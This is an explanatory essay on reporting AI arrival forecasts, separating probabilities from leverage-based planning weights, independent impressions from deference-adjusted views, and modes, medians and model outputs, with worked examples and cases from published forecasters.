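# Reporting credences separately from decision weights in AI forecasts

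## Probability, stakes and planning weight

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence, meaning systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work, usually give probabilities for a range of arrival dates. A forecaster might think such systems are 20% likely to arrive within a few years, 50% likely to arrive in the decade after that, and 30% likely to arrive later still. Many forecasters also work on making the arrival go well, through safety research, government policy or philanthropy, and use the forecasts to decide what to work on. Besides the probabilities, they have to consider in which of these futures their work would make the most difference, which may lead them to plan mainly for a future they do not expect.

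A forecaster who also plans has two sets of numbers, one for how likely each scenario is and one for how much to prepare for it. Both sets add up to 100%, so a listener can easily mistake one for the other, and over time the forecaster may too. A few reporting conventions exist to keep them separate.

### The two numbers and the rule between them

A *credence* is the probability a person gives to a claim. *Leverage* is how much good a given effort would do if a particular scenario came true. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a Forethought research note on when to spend resources on AI, uses "leverage" to mean the expected impact of a strategy if AI arrives at a certain time, regardless of how likely that time is.

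Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, combines probability and stakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility (a number for how good it is). Its example is the choice of whether to take an umbrella, which must be carried whatever the weather but prevents a soaking if it rains. A person who takes one on a 30% chance of rain has weighed a small nuisance against a large one, without forecasting rain.

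Now suppose that an hour of work aimed at scenario *i* does Lᵢ units of good if that scenario comes about, and none otherwise. If the credence in the scenario is pᵢ, the hour does pᵢ × Lᵢ units of good in expectation. These products will not in general add up to one, so the last step is to divide each by their total:

wᵢ = (pᵢ × Lᵢ) / Σⱼ (pⱼ × Lⱼ)

The result, wᵢ, is the scenario's *planning weight*, which some writers call its decision weight. Only the ratios between the leverages matter, because multiplying all of them by the same constant leaves the planning weights unchanged. A forecaster therefore doesn't have to estimate how much good her work would do in absolute terms. She can set one scenario's leverage to 1 and judge the others against it. *Timelines to what?*, a post about career choices in AI policy, applies the same rule and also rescales the weights to 100%.

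"Decision weight" also has an older meaning, which readers from psychology or economics will know first. In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) proposed that people choosing between gambles act as if they had replaced the probabilities with other numbers, which are generally lower but are higher when the probabilities are small. Those weights describe how people respond to risk, whereas a planning weight comes from a deliberate calculation about where effort would count, so "planning weight" is the safer term.

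### A worked example

Suppose the forecaster with credences of 20%, 50% and 30% for early, middle and late arrival judges that an hour of her work would do three times as much good in the early scenario as in the middle one, and half as much in the late one. Her leverages relative to the middle scenario are then 3, 1 and 0.5. These figures are illustrative, and whether early scenarios really offer more leverage is disputed.

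| Scenario | Credence | Leverage | Credence × leverage | Planning weight | Leverage applied a second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | 3 | 0.60 | 48% | 76% |
| Middle | 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 40% | 21% |
| Late | 30% | 0.5 | 0.15 | 12% | 3% |

The products sum to 1.25, and dividing each by that total gives planning weights of 48%, 40% and 12%. (The last column is a mistake, discussed below.) The early scenario gets the largest weight, although she gives it only a 20% probability, because an hour aimed at it does 0.60 units of good in expectation, compared with 0.50 for an hour aimed at the middle scenario. She can act on that difference without becoming more confident that AI will come early.

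People reason this way about ordinary hazards. In *Broad timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. Acting as if it won't erupt would be irresponsible. The mayor should draw up an evacuation plan, even while expecting not to use it. Ord recommends that governments and academics likewise put somewhat more effort into short timelines (early arrival dates for AI) "than the raw probabilities would warrant".

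Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* takes a more extreme case from the card game Magic: The Gathering, where a player who is far behind is advised to work out which draws could still win and plan for one of them, however unlikely. Suppose two cards in a deck of forty would save her, so that the chance of drawing one next is 5%. If nothing she does matters after any other draw, her leverage there is zero, and the planning weight on the 5% event is 100%. Ladish adds that a good player in this position knows that most such games are lost.

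Planning weights, unlike credences, are also specific to a person and a resource. Forethought's note gives different answers for researchers who can start work now and for funders whose money takes time to spend well. Suppose a funder shares the forecaster's 20/50/30 credences but has leverages of 0.5, 1 and 1. His planning weights are then about 11%, 56% and 33%. Someone who saw only their plans might think the two disagreed about the future, even though their credences are the same.

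A person's *effort share* is the part of her time or money that she spends on a scenario. It need not equal the planning weight. *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks readers to write down their credences for the arrival of artificial general intelligence in 2027, 2032 and 2042, the plan they would follow if they were certain of each date, and the difference each plan would make to the risk of catastrophe. They then weight each difference by its credence and follow the plan with the highest result. In the example above, the early scenario would get an effort share of 100%, although its planning weight is 48% and its credence is 20%. The tilde in the post's title leaves room to blend the plans, which may suit people who dislike the risk of achieving nothing.

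Specialising can make sense even for people who care about all three scenarios, since others will cover the rest. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney argues that people in government or at AI companies should focus on earlier dates than high-school students should, even if they all hold the same credences. As a rough compromise for the field as a whole, he suggests acting on 30th-percentile timelines, meaning the date by which one gives advanced AI a 30% chance of having arrived. This is a date for planning, not the date he thinks most likely.

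### Counting leverage twice

Suppose the forecaster writes 48/40/12 in a planning document, and a year later she or a colleague reads those figures as her probabilities. Like any careful planner, the reader then asks where work would matter most and multiplies the figures by 3, 1 and 0.5. This gives 1.44, 0.40 and 0.06, which sum to 1.90, so the new "planning weights" are about 76%, 21% and 3%.

The calculation has now counted leverage twice. The late scenario has fallen from 12% of the plan to 3%, although the forecaster still thinks it more likely than the early one. Repeating the mistake once more would make the split roughly 91/8/1. Each repetition multiplies by leverage again, so after enough of them almost the whole plan goes to the scenario with the highest leverage, whatever the original credences were, as long as that scenario's credence was above zero.

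The mistake also misleads people who have other decisions to make. The funder above needs the forecaster's credences. If he accidentally applies his own leverages to her 48/40/12, he gets about 32/53/16 instead of 11/56/33. He then puts nearly three times too much weight on early arrival because of a judgement about how useful her hours would be. The 48% would also mislead the forecaster herself when she decides how much to save for retirement. Her research leverage has no bearing on that decision, so she should use her 20% credence in early arrival.

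A reader can recover the forecaster's probabilities from her decision weights only if she also publishes her leverages. Dividing 48, 40 and 12 by leverages of 3, 1 and 0.5 gives 16, 40 and 24, which rescale to probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%. Without the leverages, the reader can't tell her from someone whose probabilities are 48%, 40% and 12% and who thinks their work is equally useful in every scenario. It is even harder to infer probabilities from what people do. Ord suspects that the community of professionals working on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging against early arrival to betting on it, but he is unsure because the full portfolio of work is hard to see.

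Listeners seem to mistake planning weight for probability, or at least forecasters expect them to. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Consider chilling out in 2028* thought the focus on very short timelines was justified for making decisions, but still expected many people to conclude that forecasters had confidently predicted them. Ord similarly observes that in public debate one camp stresses that AI could transform the world within a few years, while more conservative voices reply that ten or twenty years is more likely, and that only the first camp is weighting by importance. In the worked example both camps are right, because early arrival deserves the most planning but probably won't happen.

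### Drift and honest updating

Labeling the number would have prevented the double count above, which is a misreading. A slower version of this error can develop in the forecaster's own thinking. *Drift* occurs when a stated credence moves toward the planning weight without new evidence to explain the change. For example, a forecaster might say 20% for early arrival this year, 28% next year and 35% the year after. She has spent that time reading about, talking about and working on early arrival, but she cannot name anything she learned that made it more probable.

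Eliezer Yudkowsky's dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017) contains an early statement of the worry. One character, Amber, learns that her project will almost certainly fail if her adviser is right. She proposes to assume that the adviser is wrong, since the project could succeed only in that case. The adviser could just about forgive doing this once in a lifetime, but warns that if Amber keeps making unlikely assumptions, the world she is planning for will have almost no chance of being the real one. For example, three independent assumptions with a 20% probability each are all true less than 1% of the time. Amber's approach is cruder than planning by weights because it ignores every other scenario and keeps no record of how improbable the chosen one was.

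A rising credence does not prove drift, because credences should move when evidence comes in. Bayes' theorem, the rule for moving them, has the same form as the rule for planning weights, with the likelihood of the evidence in place of leverage. One multiplies the credence in each scenario by the probability of the observed evidence if that scenario is true, then rescales to 100%. Evidence could therefore legitimately take the forecaster from 20/50/30 to 48/40/12, but she would have to observe something three times as probable if AI is coming early as if it is coming in the middle period, and half as probable if it is coming late. She has only judged that her work would be three times as useful if AI comes early. That judgement bears on the value of her hours, and absorbing the planning weight into her credence would wrongly treat it as evidence about when AI will come.

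A forecaster's credence today should also equal the average of the credences she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on updating about AI risk, points out that she should therefore never think it more than 50% likely that her credence will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. Suppose she puts early arrival at 20% now but thinks there is a 60% chance that she will put it at 40% by next year. Her average future credence is then at least 24%, so 20% is too low by her own estimates. If she still insists that 20% is right, she must be expecting something other than evidence to change her mind.

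People sometimes summarize conservation of expected evidence as the claim that nobody can predict the direction of her own updates. *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* counts this as a mild error, because the claim holds exactly only in symmetric cases, such as a starting belief of 50–50. If the coming year will settle whether AI arrives early, a forecaster at 20% should be 80% confident that her credence will fall, and the 20% chance that it jumps to 100% keeps its expected value at 20%. Honest updates can therefore have a predictable direction, and distinguishing them from drift takes statistical tests on a long record of forecasts.

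Drift is harder for the forecaster herself to notice for two reasons. First, as a commenter on the argmax exercise pointed out, someone who acts as though certain of one date has no reason to pick a plan that would teach her anything about the others, so her later reassessments rest on little new evidence. Second, the rule assumes she can judge likelihood and value separately and then combine them. *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights* (Weber, 1994) reviewed work from several areas of psychology and reported a growing consensus that this assumption is too simplistic. If so, a forecaster can multiply correctly and still start from a credence that the stakes have already influenced.

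### The conventions

Four conventions deal with the places where another number can pass for a final probability.

1. A forecaster states her *independent impression*, which is what she would believe from the arguments and evidence alone, separately from her *all-things-considered probability*, the final credence after she has allowed for other people's views and for doubts about her own model.
2. She names the statistic she is reporting, so that readers know whether a year is her single most likely year, her median (the year by which she gives a 50% chance), the output of a formal model, or a forecast that holds only on some condition.
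3. She gives the planning weight beside the all-things-considered probability, with a label on each.
4. She labels betting odds as odds, because their *implied probability*, at which the bet would break even if nothing but the odds mattered, may differ from her credence.

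## One's own view and the view after hearing others

A forecaster who keeps decision weights out of her probabilities can still adjust those probabilities toward other people's. Usually she should, because a colleague who has studied the same question and reached a different answer may have noticed something she missed. But if she reports the adjusted probability as her independent view, listeners who have also heard from the colleague will count his opinion twice.

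Suppose the forecaster in the worked example would put early, middle and late arrival at 30%, 50% and 20% based only on the arguments and data she has examined. Her colleagues' forecasts average 10%, 50% and 40%. She trusts that average about as much as her own reasoning, so she takes the midpoint, which gives her credences of 20%, 50% and 30%. The 30/50/20 split is her independent impression, and 20/50/30 is her all-things-considered probability. If someone asks how likely early arrival is, she could truthfully answer 30% or 20%, so she has to say which one she is giving.

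### Where the distinction comes from

In April 2008 Rolf Nelson, a commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias, complained that there was no accepted term for what each person thinks before taking others' opinions into account. The EA Forum entry *Independent impression* traces the concept to this comment. Hal Finney took up the problem on the same blog that day in *Naming beliefs* (Finney, 2008). He pointed out that this earlier belief is arguably more helpful to know than the one formed after hearing others, even for majoritarians, who think people should generally adopt the majority's view. If everyone adopts the majority view and reports only that, a newcomer who polls them learns nothing about how the evidence looked to each of them. Yudkowsky suggested the name "independent impression" and Anna Salamon seconded it, though others preferred different names.

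A year later Salamon and Steve Rayhawk explained why a community might want the distinction. Their LessWrong post *The ethic of hand-washing and community epistemic practice* (2009) looked for habits that would help accurate beliefs spread and keep inaccurate ones contained, even when nobody knows which are which. Hand-washing similarly limits disease even when nobody knows who is ill. One candidate was to pass on only what one has checked personally, but people can check so little that this rule would be too restrictive. Salamon and Rayhawk thought Nelson's proposal more promising. People would separate "impressions", which rest on evidence they have verified themselves, from "beliefs", which also draw on other people's impressions. They could then learn from each other without mistaking evidence they had already counted for new evidence.

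Few people used the distinction over the next several years. It came back around 2017, when Katja Grace applied it in a number of posts and Gregory Lewis arrived at an equivalent one. Lewis was defending epistemic modesty, the practice of giving other people's views heavy weight in one's own credences. According to the EA Forum entry, he separated "credence by my lights" from "credence all things considered", and Claire Zabel pointed out that these matched the existing terms.

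In *Independent impressions* (2021), Michael Aird describes how he tries to keep track of his independent impressions separately from his all-things-considered beliefs. He tries to feel comfortable reporting an impression even when people with more expertise disagree, and to make clear which of the two he is reporting. He bases decisions on his all-things-considered beliefs. For example, his impression was that humanity might be more likely to end up in a dystopia it can't escape than to go extinct, and that this risk deserved more attention. Few people who had thought hard about such risks agreed, so he moved his all-things-considered belief towards theirs and used that belief to guide his research and career.

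### Why a group needs the label

Suppose Ana, Raj and Mei are estimating the chance that AI will arrive early. Working alone, Ana would say 60%, Raj 20% and Mei 20%, for an average of about 33%. Averaging is a crude way to pool opinions, but it makes the error easy to follow. Ana speaks first. Raj moves halfway towards her and says 40%, without explaining how he got there. Mei averages their two figures with her own and gets (60 + 40 + 20) / 3 = 40%.

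Mei meant to give each person a third of the weight. But Raj's 40% was already an equal mix of his own view and Ana's, so Ana's opinion received half the weight and Raj's only a sixth. If Raj had said "20% on my own, 40% after hearing Ana", Mei would have averaged 60, 20 and 20 and reached 33%. Raj could also have said that he had moved halfway to Ana's 60%, and Mei could have worked back from his 40% to his original 20%.

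The error persists as more people join. Suppose seven others enter the conversation, each of whom would say 20% alone, and each averages every figure announced so far with her own. The fourth person calculates (60 + 40 + 40 + 20) / 4 = 40%, and everyone after her also gets 40%. The average of the ten independent impressions is 24%, yet nine of the ten people announce 40%. A visitor who asked around the room would find near-unanimity and couldn't tell that those nine people would each have said 20% alone. In an *information cascade* like this one, which forecasters also call a deference cascade, later speakers repeat earlier opinions and listeners mistake the repetition for independent support. Aird says he keeps his habits partly to avoid such cascades, and worries that without those habits a community's beliefs might become too certain and too alike.

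Granovskiy et al. (2015) note that groups can reduce this problem if members form their opinions independently before conferring. The Delphi method, a technique for group decisions, surveys everyone's initial opinion before any exchange. Public argument about AI has no such stage. Forecasters publish at different times and read each other, and they revise their estimates for different reasons. According to Lorenz (2011), people who see others' estimates may revise their own because they suspect the others know more, because crowds are often right, because of peer pressure, or because discussing the facts changed their minds. Mei can't tell from Raj's bare 40% whether he learned something from Ana or only wanted to agree with her.

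A group can lose accuracy when everyone defers to its most accurate member. *Six Roles for Inclination*, a philosophy paper, describes a team of five people who answer logic problems by majority vote. Violet is right 90% of the time and each of the others 75%. If they make their mistakes independently and each votes for her own answer, the majority is right about 93% of the time. If everyone copies Violet, the team is right 90% of the time.

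With these reliabilities, if one teammate copies Violet, her answer has two votes out of five and the team's accuracy stays at 93%. A second copier gives her answer three votes, enough to decide every problem, and accuracy drops to 90%. Copying is better than voting independently when the best member is far more accurate than the others, for example at 99% against 60%. Independence is also likely to help AI forecasters less than it helps the logic team, because forecasters read many of the same papers and so tend to share some mistakes.

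Ash herself should still believe Violet if she works out one answer and then sees that Violet has the opposite one. The odds that Ash is right are then (0.75 × 0.10) to (0.25 × 0.90), or one to three. Her independent impression gives her own answer a probability of 75%, but her all-things-considered probability for it is 25%. She can still help the team by submitting the answer she thinks is probably wrong, as long as everyone knows that the votes are independent impressions.

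### What counts as one's own view

Salamon and Rayhawk's "impressions" rest only on evidence a person has verified herself. Very little in AI forecasting would qualify, since hardly anyone measures chip production or tests the newest models themselves. Hanson (2009), in *Comment on 'The ethic of hand-washing and community epistemic practice'*, liked the idea of marking direct and indirect evidence but objected that evidence can be indirect to varying degrees. He compared someone who has just looked up a fact in an encyclopedia with someone who vaguely remembers looking it up long ago, and asked whether such a fact is an impression or a belief. Another commenter replied that some languages mark the source of a statement grammatically. In Eastern Pomo, a verb takes one of four endings, depending on whether the speaker knows the thing directly, sensed it other than by sight, inferred it or heard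 it from someone.

Hanson's objection is a serious problem for the 2009 definition and a smaller one for Aird's. Under Aird's definition, an independent impression may include other people's reasons, as far as one knows them, and leaves out only the fact that they hold the view. A forecaster who is convinced by an argument that a chip shortage will slow AI down should change her independent impression. If she can't follow the argument but knows that its author has a good record, she should change only her all-things-considered probability. Her independent impression can also take into account a published measurement of how well AI systems write code, while ignoring what the people who made it think about arrival dates.

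Aird's definition still leaves some cases unclear, because a forecaster may use an expert's guess for an input that nobody has measured. This is deference on a small question within the larger one, and the forecaster can handle it by saying whose guess it was.

Another difficulty is that an independent impression is not always what one *would* believe without the others. In an example from *Six Roles for Inclination*, Ash always looks at her teammates' answers unless she is alone, and when she is alone she gets too anxious to come up with anything. Without her teammates she would have no answer, yet today she has worked the problem through and has one. The impression can't be defined as whatever she believed first either, since she might see a teammate's answer before she starts. The paper instead treats it as a judgement she makes now on part of the evidence, setting aside other people's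 opinions. Jurors similarly set aside part of the evidence when a judge tells them to disregard a video that the police obtained without a warrant.

A forecaster who has already heard everyone's number can still form an independent impression by asking what she thinks the arguments and data support, leaving out who endorses the conclusion. This is easier to do honestly if she wrote down a figure and her reasons before reading anyone else's. One commenter on Aird's post doubted that people could keep their own impression separate from their view after hearing others for long, and expected each to influence the other. Another advised people whose main contribution is their opinions to focus mostly on the substance and to some extent ignore what others conclude. That would make their beliefs less useful for their own decisions but more useful to everyone else.

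### Building the all-things-considered probability

In the early 2020s, Ben Snodin, a self-described non-expert, spent about 40 hours on a personal forecast of when AI would have at least as large an effect on the world's trajectory as the Industrial Revolution, and he published each step. His dates are outdated, but his method is still a useful model because he put figures on how far he deferred to others.

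1. He made a forecast of his own, which he called his inside view. It started from a 57% probability that even AI able to do a large share of mental work as well and as cheaply as people would not change the world that much. Within the remaining 43%, he considered one case in which neural networks basically work, using his own version of a framework by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra. For the case in which they don't, he guessed the probabilities date by date.
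2. He made an outside view by taking a weighted average of existing forecasts. It included a statistical model by Tom Davidson with a weight of 30%, a 2016 survey of AI researchers with 10%, people who expected AI soon with 10%, and a person who expected it late with 10%.
3. He listed biases that might have affected the forecasts, noted which way each correction would push, and let opposing ones cancel. He then moved the inside view three years later and raised its probabilities by a tenth, and moved the outside view seven years later.
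4. He combined the results, giving 20% of the weight to the adjusted inside view, 40% to the adjusted outside view and 40% to the outside view without adjustment. He left half of the outside view alone because the corrections themselves came from his own judgement.

For a single date, the last step is a weighted average of three probabilities. Suppose the adjusted inside view gives a 40% probability of early arrival, the adjusted outside view 14% and the unadjusted outside view 16%. The all-things-considered probability is 0.2 × 40% + 0.4 × 14% + 0.4 × 16% = 20%. Because other people's forecasts get 80% of the weight, a ten-point rise in the forecaster's own view raises the result by only two points.

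Snodin warned that the result was sensitive to which forecasts he included and how he weighted them, and that almost all of them came from one community. He also thought that community had heavily influenced his inside view. If so, its opinion entered both his inside view and the forecasts he combined with it, and the true weight on his own reasoning was below 20%. A reader added that giving 10% to "short timelines people" and 10% to "long timelines people" seemed to reward opinions for being in circulation, and suggested instead giving weight to particular people whose reasoning one had examined and couldn't fault. A commenter on Aird's post said that people may be unconcerned about a risk because of a good argument one hasn't heard, or because they have never thought about it, and that only the first is much reason to change one's mind.

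The discussion under Snodin's forecast also shows that readers can mistake an unlabeled intermediate number for a final view. One reader found the 57% very difficult to believe and said that even 10% would be a stretch. Another noticed that Snodin deferred heavily on arrival dates but apparently not at all on this figure. Snodin replied that the 57% was only his inside view and that he probably hadn't made this clear. His two views were far apart on arrival dates, with about a 20% chance of such AI by 2100 on his inside view and about 40% on his overall view.

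After all this, Snodin wrote that he still wasn't sure how much he "really believed" the forecasts. His doubt matters for reporting because a weighted average is a forecaster's credence only if she accepts the result. If she wouldn't rely on the number, she should revise the weights or present it as the output of a procedure.

### Two meanings of "inside view"

Snodin also said he was confused about the difference between inside and outside views, and that the exercise hadn't helped. In the older usage, from the psychology of judgement, an inside view is a forecast from the details of the case at hand, and an outside view is a forecast from how often similar cases have turned out a certain way. People who forecast AI often use "inside view" for their own reasoning and "outside view" for what other people think. Snodin's outside view covered both senses, since Davidson's model drew on reference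 classes (sets of comparable cases), while the survey and the individual forecasts were other people's opinions. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses "Outside View" in the newer sense. Its author leaves some probability for very late arrival partly because some smart people disagree with him.

The two distinctions cut across each other, as the table shows.

| | Reasoning from details of the case | Reasoning from base rates |
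|---|---|---|
| The forecaster assesses the evidence herself | Independent impression; inside view in both senses | Independent impression; outside view in the older sense only |
| The forecaster adopts someone else's conclusion on trust | Deference; outside view in the newer sense only | Deference; outside view in both senses |

A forecaster who works out how often past technologies transformed the economy within twenty years is taking an outside view in the older sense, but her estimate is still her independent impression. If she adopts a colleague's detailed story about chips and algorithms because she trusts him, she is deferring, even though the story is an inside view in the older sense. When a commenter suggested the names "inside beliefs" and "outside beliefs", Aird resisted partly because of this overlap. He added that an all-things-considered belief includes one's own impression,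 while "outside" suggests that it doesn't. "Independent impression" and "all-things-considered probability" avoid both problems.

### How two forecasters report deference

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied to Ord's essay on broad timelines by putting the probability of fully automated AI research and development at perhaps 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. In a footnote he explained that he usually states probabilities somewhat closer to the view he held before deferring to others, to avoid deference cascades. Deferring makes his distribution a bit wider and its median later, but also raises his probability of very short timelines. He doubted that this made much difference, and said he couldn't fully separate the two views because his own had grown out of conversations with many people.

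The footnote explains how the figures relate to his final view, which readers of most published forecasts have to guess. But "somewhat closer" means that the published numbers are neither his independent impression nor his all-things-considered probability, and it gives the direction of the difference but not its size. He also used the numbers to argue that most people should focus on short timelines. That is advice about what to do, so by Aird's rule it should rest on the all-things-considered figures. The gap is probably too small to change his conclusion, but readers could check this if he gave both sets.

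Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the team behind the scenario *AI 2027*, says that one input to his forecast partly reflects deference to others. In a 2026 update, he and his co-authors estimated when AI will be able to take over the work of human programmers at the leading AI company. Their simplest method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 at the time of the update and 20 at the point where AI can take over. Surveys of employees at the AI company Anthropic, corrected for one model that was ahead of the trend, imply that uplift minus one doubles about every three and a half months. Kokotajlo uses five months, partly in deference to Greenblatt and his co-author Eli Lifland, who both think the doubling time is longer.

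Kokotajlo explains where his five-month doubling time came from, so a reader can see how much it matters. Uplift minus one has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or roughly 21 months at his figure and 15 months at the survey's. The 15 months isn't necessarily his independent impression, though, since he suspects that the employees overestimate their own speed-up. His figure for today's uplift also relies partly on a private estimate by Greenblatt, so it is an expert's guess rather than a measurement.

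Cotra has written that she now defers heavily on AI timelines to Greenblatt and people like him, including engineers at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. Her reason is that they understand the arguments as well as she does and have much more hands-on experience with the newest systems. Averaging the forecasts of Greenblatt, Cotra and Kokotajlo as three separate opinions would therefore count part of Greenblatt's three times. Readers need the forecasters' statements about deference to discover this, because the three probabilities alone might look like three experts agreeing independently.

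### Which number to act on

The all-things-considered probability is the better starting point for decisions because it uses evidence that the independent impression deliberately leaves out. Few patients with a minor ailment would set aside their doctor's opinion just because they hadn't checked the reasoning. The all-things-considered probability is also the better one to adjust for leverage. If the forecaster in the worked example applied her leverages to her independent impression instead, her planning weight on early arrival would be 60%, not 48%. The extra weight would come from ignoring colleagues she trusts as much as herself.

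A commenter on Aird's post argued for the opposite rule. If all members of a community act on similar all-things-considered beliefs, they may all focus on the scenario that seems most likely, whereas if each acts on her own impression, their efforts will spread in rough proportion to the community's views. People also know their own views in more detail, and someone who acts on a belief taken from others may later discover that she misunderstood what it implied. She may also be more motivated by work that makes sense to her.

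Aird accepted the points about understanding and motivation but doubted the one about crowding. He imagined Alice, who thinks X is most important but is much better suited to Y, and Bob, who is in the opposite position. If they trust each other's judgement, both may prefer that Alice does Y and Bob does X. He thought a community could avoid crowding by keeping track of its uncertainty and deliberately spreading its work. The commenter replied that this requires someone to see where the effort is going.

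The commenter's three arguments concern how much good a person's work would do, and none of them makes any scenario more probable. Crowding lowers the leverage of one more person in the popular scenario, while understanding and motivation raise the leverage of work that suits a person. A forecaster can account for all three in her leverages and keep her all-things-considered probability as her credence.

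In discussion, a forecaster's independent impression is usually more valuable, because other people can combine it with their own without counting anyone's view twice. But a listener who wants to know how likely early arrival is may mistake 30% for her final answer and plan around it. She can give both numbers by saying, "30% by my own reasoning, 20% after giving my colleagues' average equal weight."

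## Modes, medians, model outputs and conditional forecasts

A forecaster's all-things-considered view is a spread of probability over many years, but most people who ask for it want a single date. She can truthfully give several, such as the mode or the median. A listener who hears one this year and another next year may conclude that she has changed her mind, when she has only reported a different statistic.

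### The most likely year and the median

The forecaster in the worked example puts early, middle and late arrival at 20%, 50% and 30%. Suppose early means the next three years and middle means the ten years after that, and that she spreads her credence over single years like this:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
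| Chance of arrival that year (%) | 4 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 30 |
| Chance of arrival by the end of it (%) | 4 | 11 | 20 | 28 | 35 | 41 | 47 | 52 | 57 | 61 | 64 | 67 | 70 | 100 |

Her *mode*, the single most likely year, is year 3. Her median is year 8, where the bottom row first passes 50%. She could tell one reporter "year 3" and another "year 8" on the same day, and both reports would be accurate as long as they named the statistic.

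The mode comes first because the distribution is *right-skewed*, with a long tail of late dates. AI can't arrive before today, but it might take many decades. The total probability of a late arrival is large, but it is spread over so many years that no single late year is likely. A reader on the blog of the AI Futures Project, the research group that Kokotajlo founded, added that AI also improves slowly in the cases where it arrives late, which spreads the late dates out further.

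Published forecasts can be far more skewed than this example. At the end of 2025 Lifland forecast when an *automated coder* would arrive, meaning AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. He gave a 10% chance that it would come by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The first two dates are five years apart, and the last two more than fifty.

A mode alone gives little information about a forecast. The forecaster's most likely single year is year 3, but she thinks there is only a 9% chance that AI arrives in that year and a 20% chance that it arrives by the end of it. The mode also depends on how she groups the years. Her most likely single year is in the early period, but the middle period is the most likely of the three periods as a whole. Regrouping doesn't change the median. The mean is less useful than either. If the average arrival year within her late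 period is year 30, her mean is about year 13, and if she gives any probability to AI never arriving, she has no finite mean.

A median still doesn't show how unsure she is. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends against reducing an expert survey to the year by which respondents expect a 50% chance of advanced AI. It also reports the range of years between a 20% and an 80% chance. For this forecaster, that range starts at year 3 and ends some time after year 13.

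### Model outputs and final forecasts

Some published dates come from a formal model, and a single model can also give more than one date. Suppose AI has to get through two stages, and each independently takes one year with 60% probability and four years with 40%. The median length of each stage is one year. If the modeller sets every parameter to its median and runs the model once, AI arrives in two years.

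But both stages go quickly only 36% of the time. In 48% of cases one is quick and the other slow, which takes five years, and in the remaining 16% both are slow, which takes eight. The median arrival is therefore five years away. A modeller finds that figure with a *Monte Carlo simulation*, which runs the model many times with randomly drawn parameters. Someone could honestly report the same model's prediction as either two years or five.

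The same thing happens in practice. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) compares the group's newest model with its April 2025 model. Both forecast when a *superhuman coder* will arrive, meaning AI that programs as well as a project's best engineers and much faster. With median parameters, the April model gave January 2027 if the length of the tasks that AI can complete grows faster than exponentially, and September 2028 if it grows exponentially. Whether growth is faster than exponential is closer to a yes-or-no question than to a quantity with a median, so even median parameters did not give a single date. The new model, run the same way, gave December 2031.

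None of these dates is a final forecast, because the forecaster may think the model leaves something out. In January 2026, Lifland's all-things-considered median for an automated coder was about a year and a half later than his model output, to allow for mistakes he hadn't found and for shortages of training data, which the model doesn't treat separately. His all-things-considered median for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy.

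The model's median dates were late 2030 for the automated coder and about mid-2036 for the expert-level AI, while Lifland's were mid-2032 and January 2035. The gap between the two milestones was about five and a half years in the model and two and a half in Lifland's forecast. Because Lifland's date was later than the model's for the first milestone but earlier for the second, someone who knew only that he is more cautious than his model would have adjusted the second date in the wrong direction.

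Lifland had made a similar correction in April 2025, when the model's date for a superhuman coder was December 2028 and his own was 2030. He now thinks 2030 looks more right, and counts this as a reason to move the new model's date later too, though by less because he trusts that model more. This is weak support for making such corrections, because he was judging his old forecast by his newer one, before any superhuman coder had arrived.

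Kokotajlo instead kept the model's median but widened the spread in both directions, giving a 9% chance of things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that there is still no AGI (artificial general intelligence) in 2050. He intuitively expected earlier dates than the model gave, but he mostly went with the model. Reporting only the medians would hide the difference between the model's output and his own forecast.

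### The year in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI automates coding early in 2027 and becomes far better than people at every mental task within about a year. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the team began the first draft in January 2024. By publication in April 2025, his median had moved to 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland told Filan (2026) that the team kept the earlier year partly because moving it would have meant a lot of rewriting. They also wanted the scenario to represent Kokotajlo's view instead of a blend, and Lifland thought it better to give one person the final say than to design the story by committee. The other authors could accept 2027 because, although it had started as one author's median, by publication it was roughly everyone's mode. According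 to Lifland, each of them gave at least about a 20% chance to superhuman coders by 2027.

Scott Alexander, a co-author, explained this at the launch in *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He wrote that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction, that others on the team had later medians, and that readers might think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning he saw about a 20% chance of events moving that fast or faster. Year 3 has the same position in the table above.

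Other readers had less information. The scenario's website mentioned the authors' longer timelines in a footnote, and a technical supplement had a table of their final views. In the foreword, the authors called it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade, but they didn't explain what kind of estimate 2027 was. In a New York Times article, reprinted by The Star as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), Kokotajlo more bluntly predicted AI agents "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so". Most newspaper readers would take that as the date he expected, although his median was 2028.

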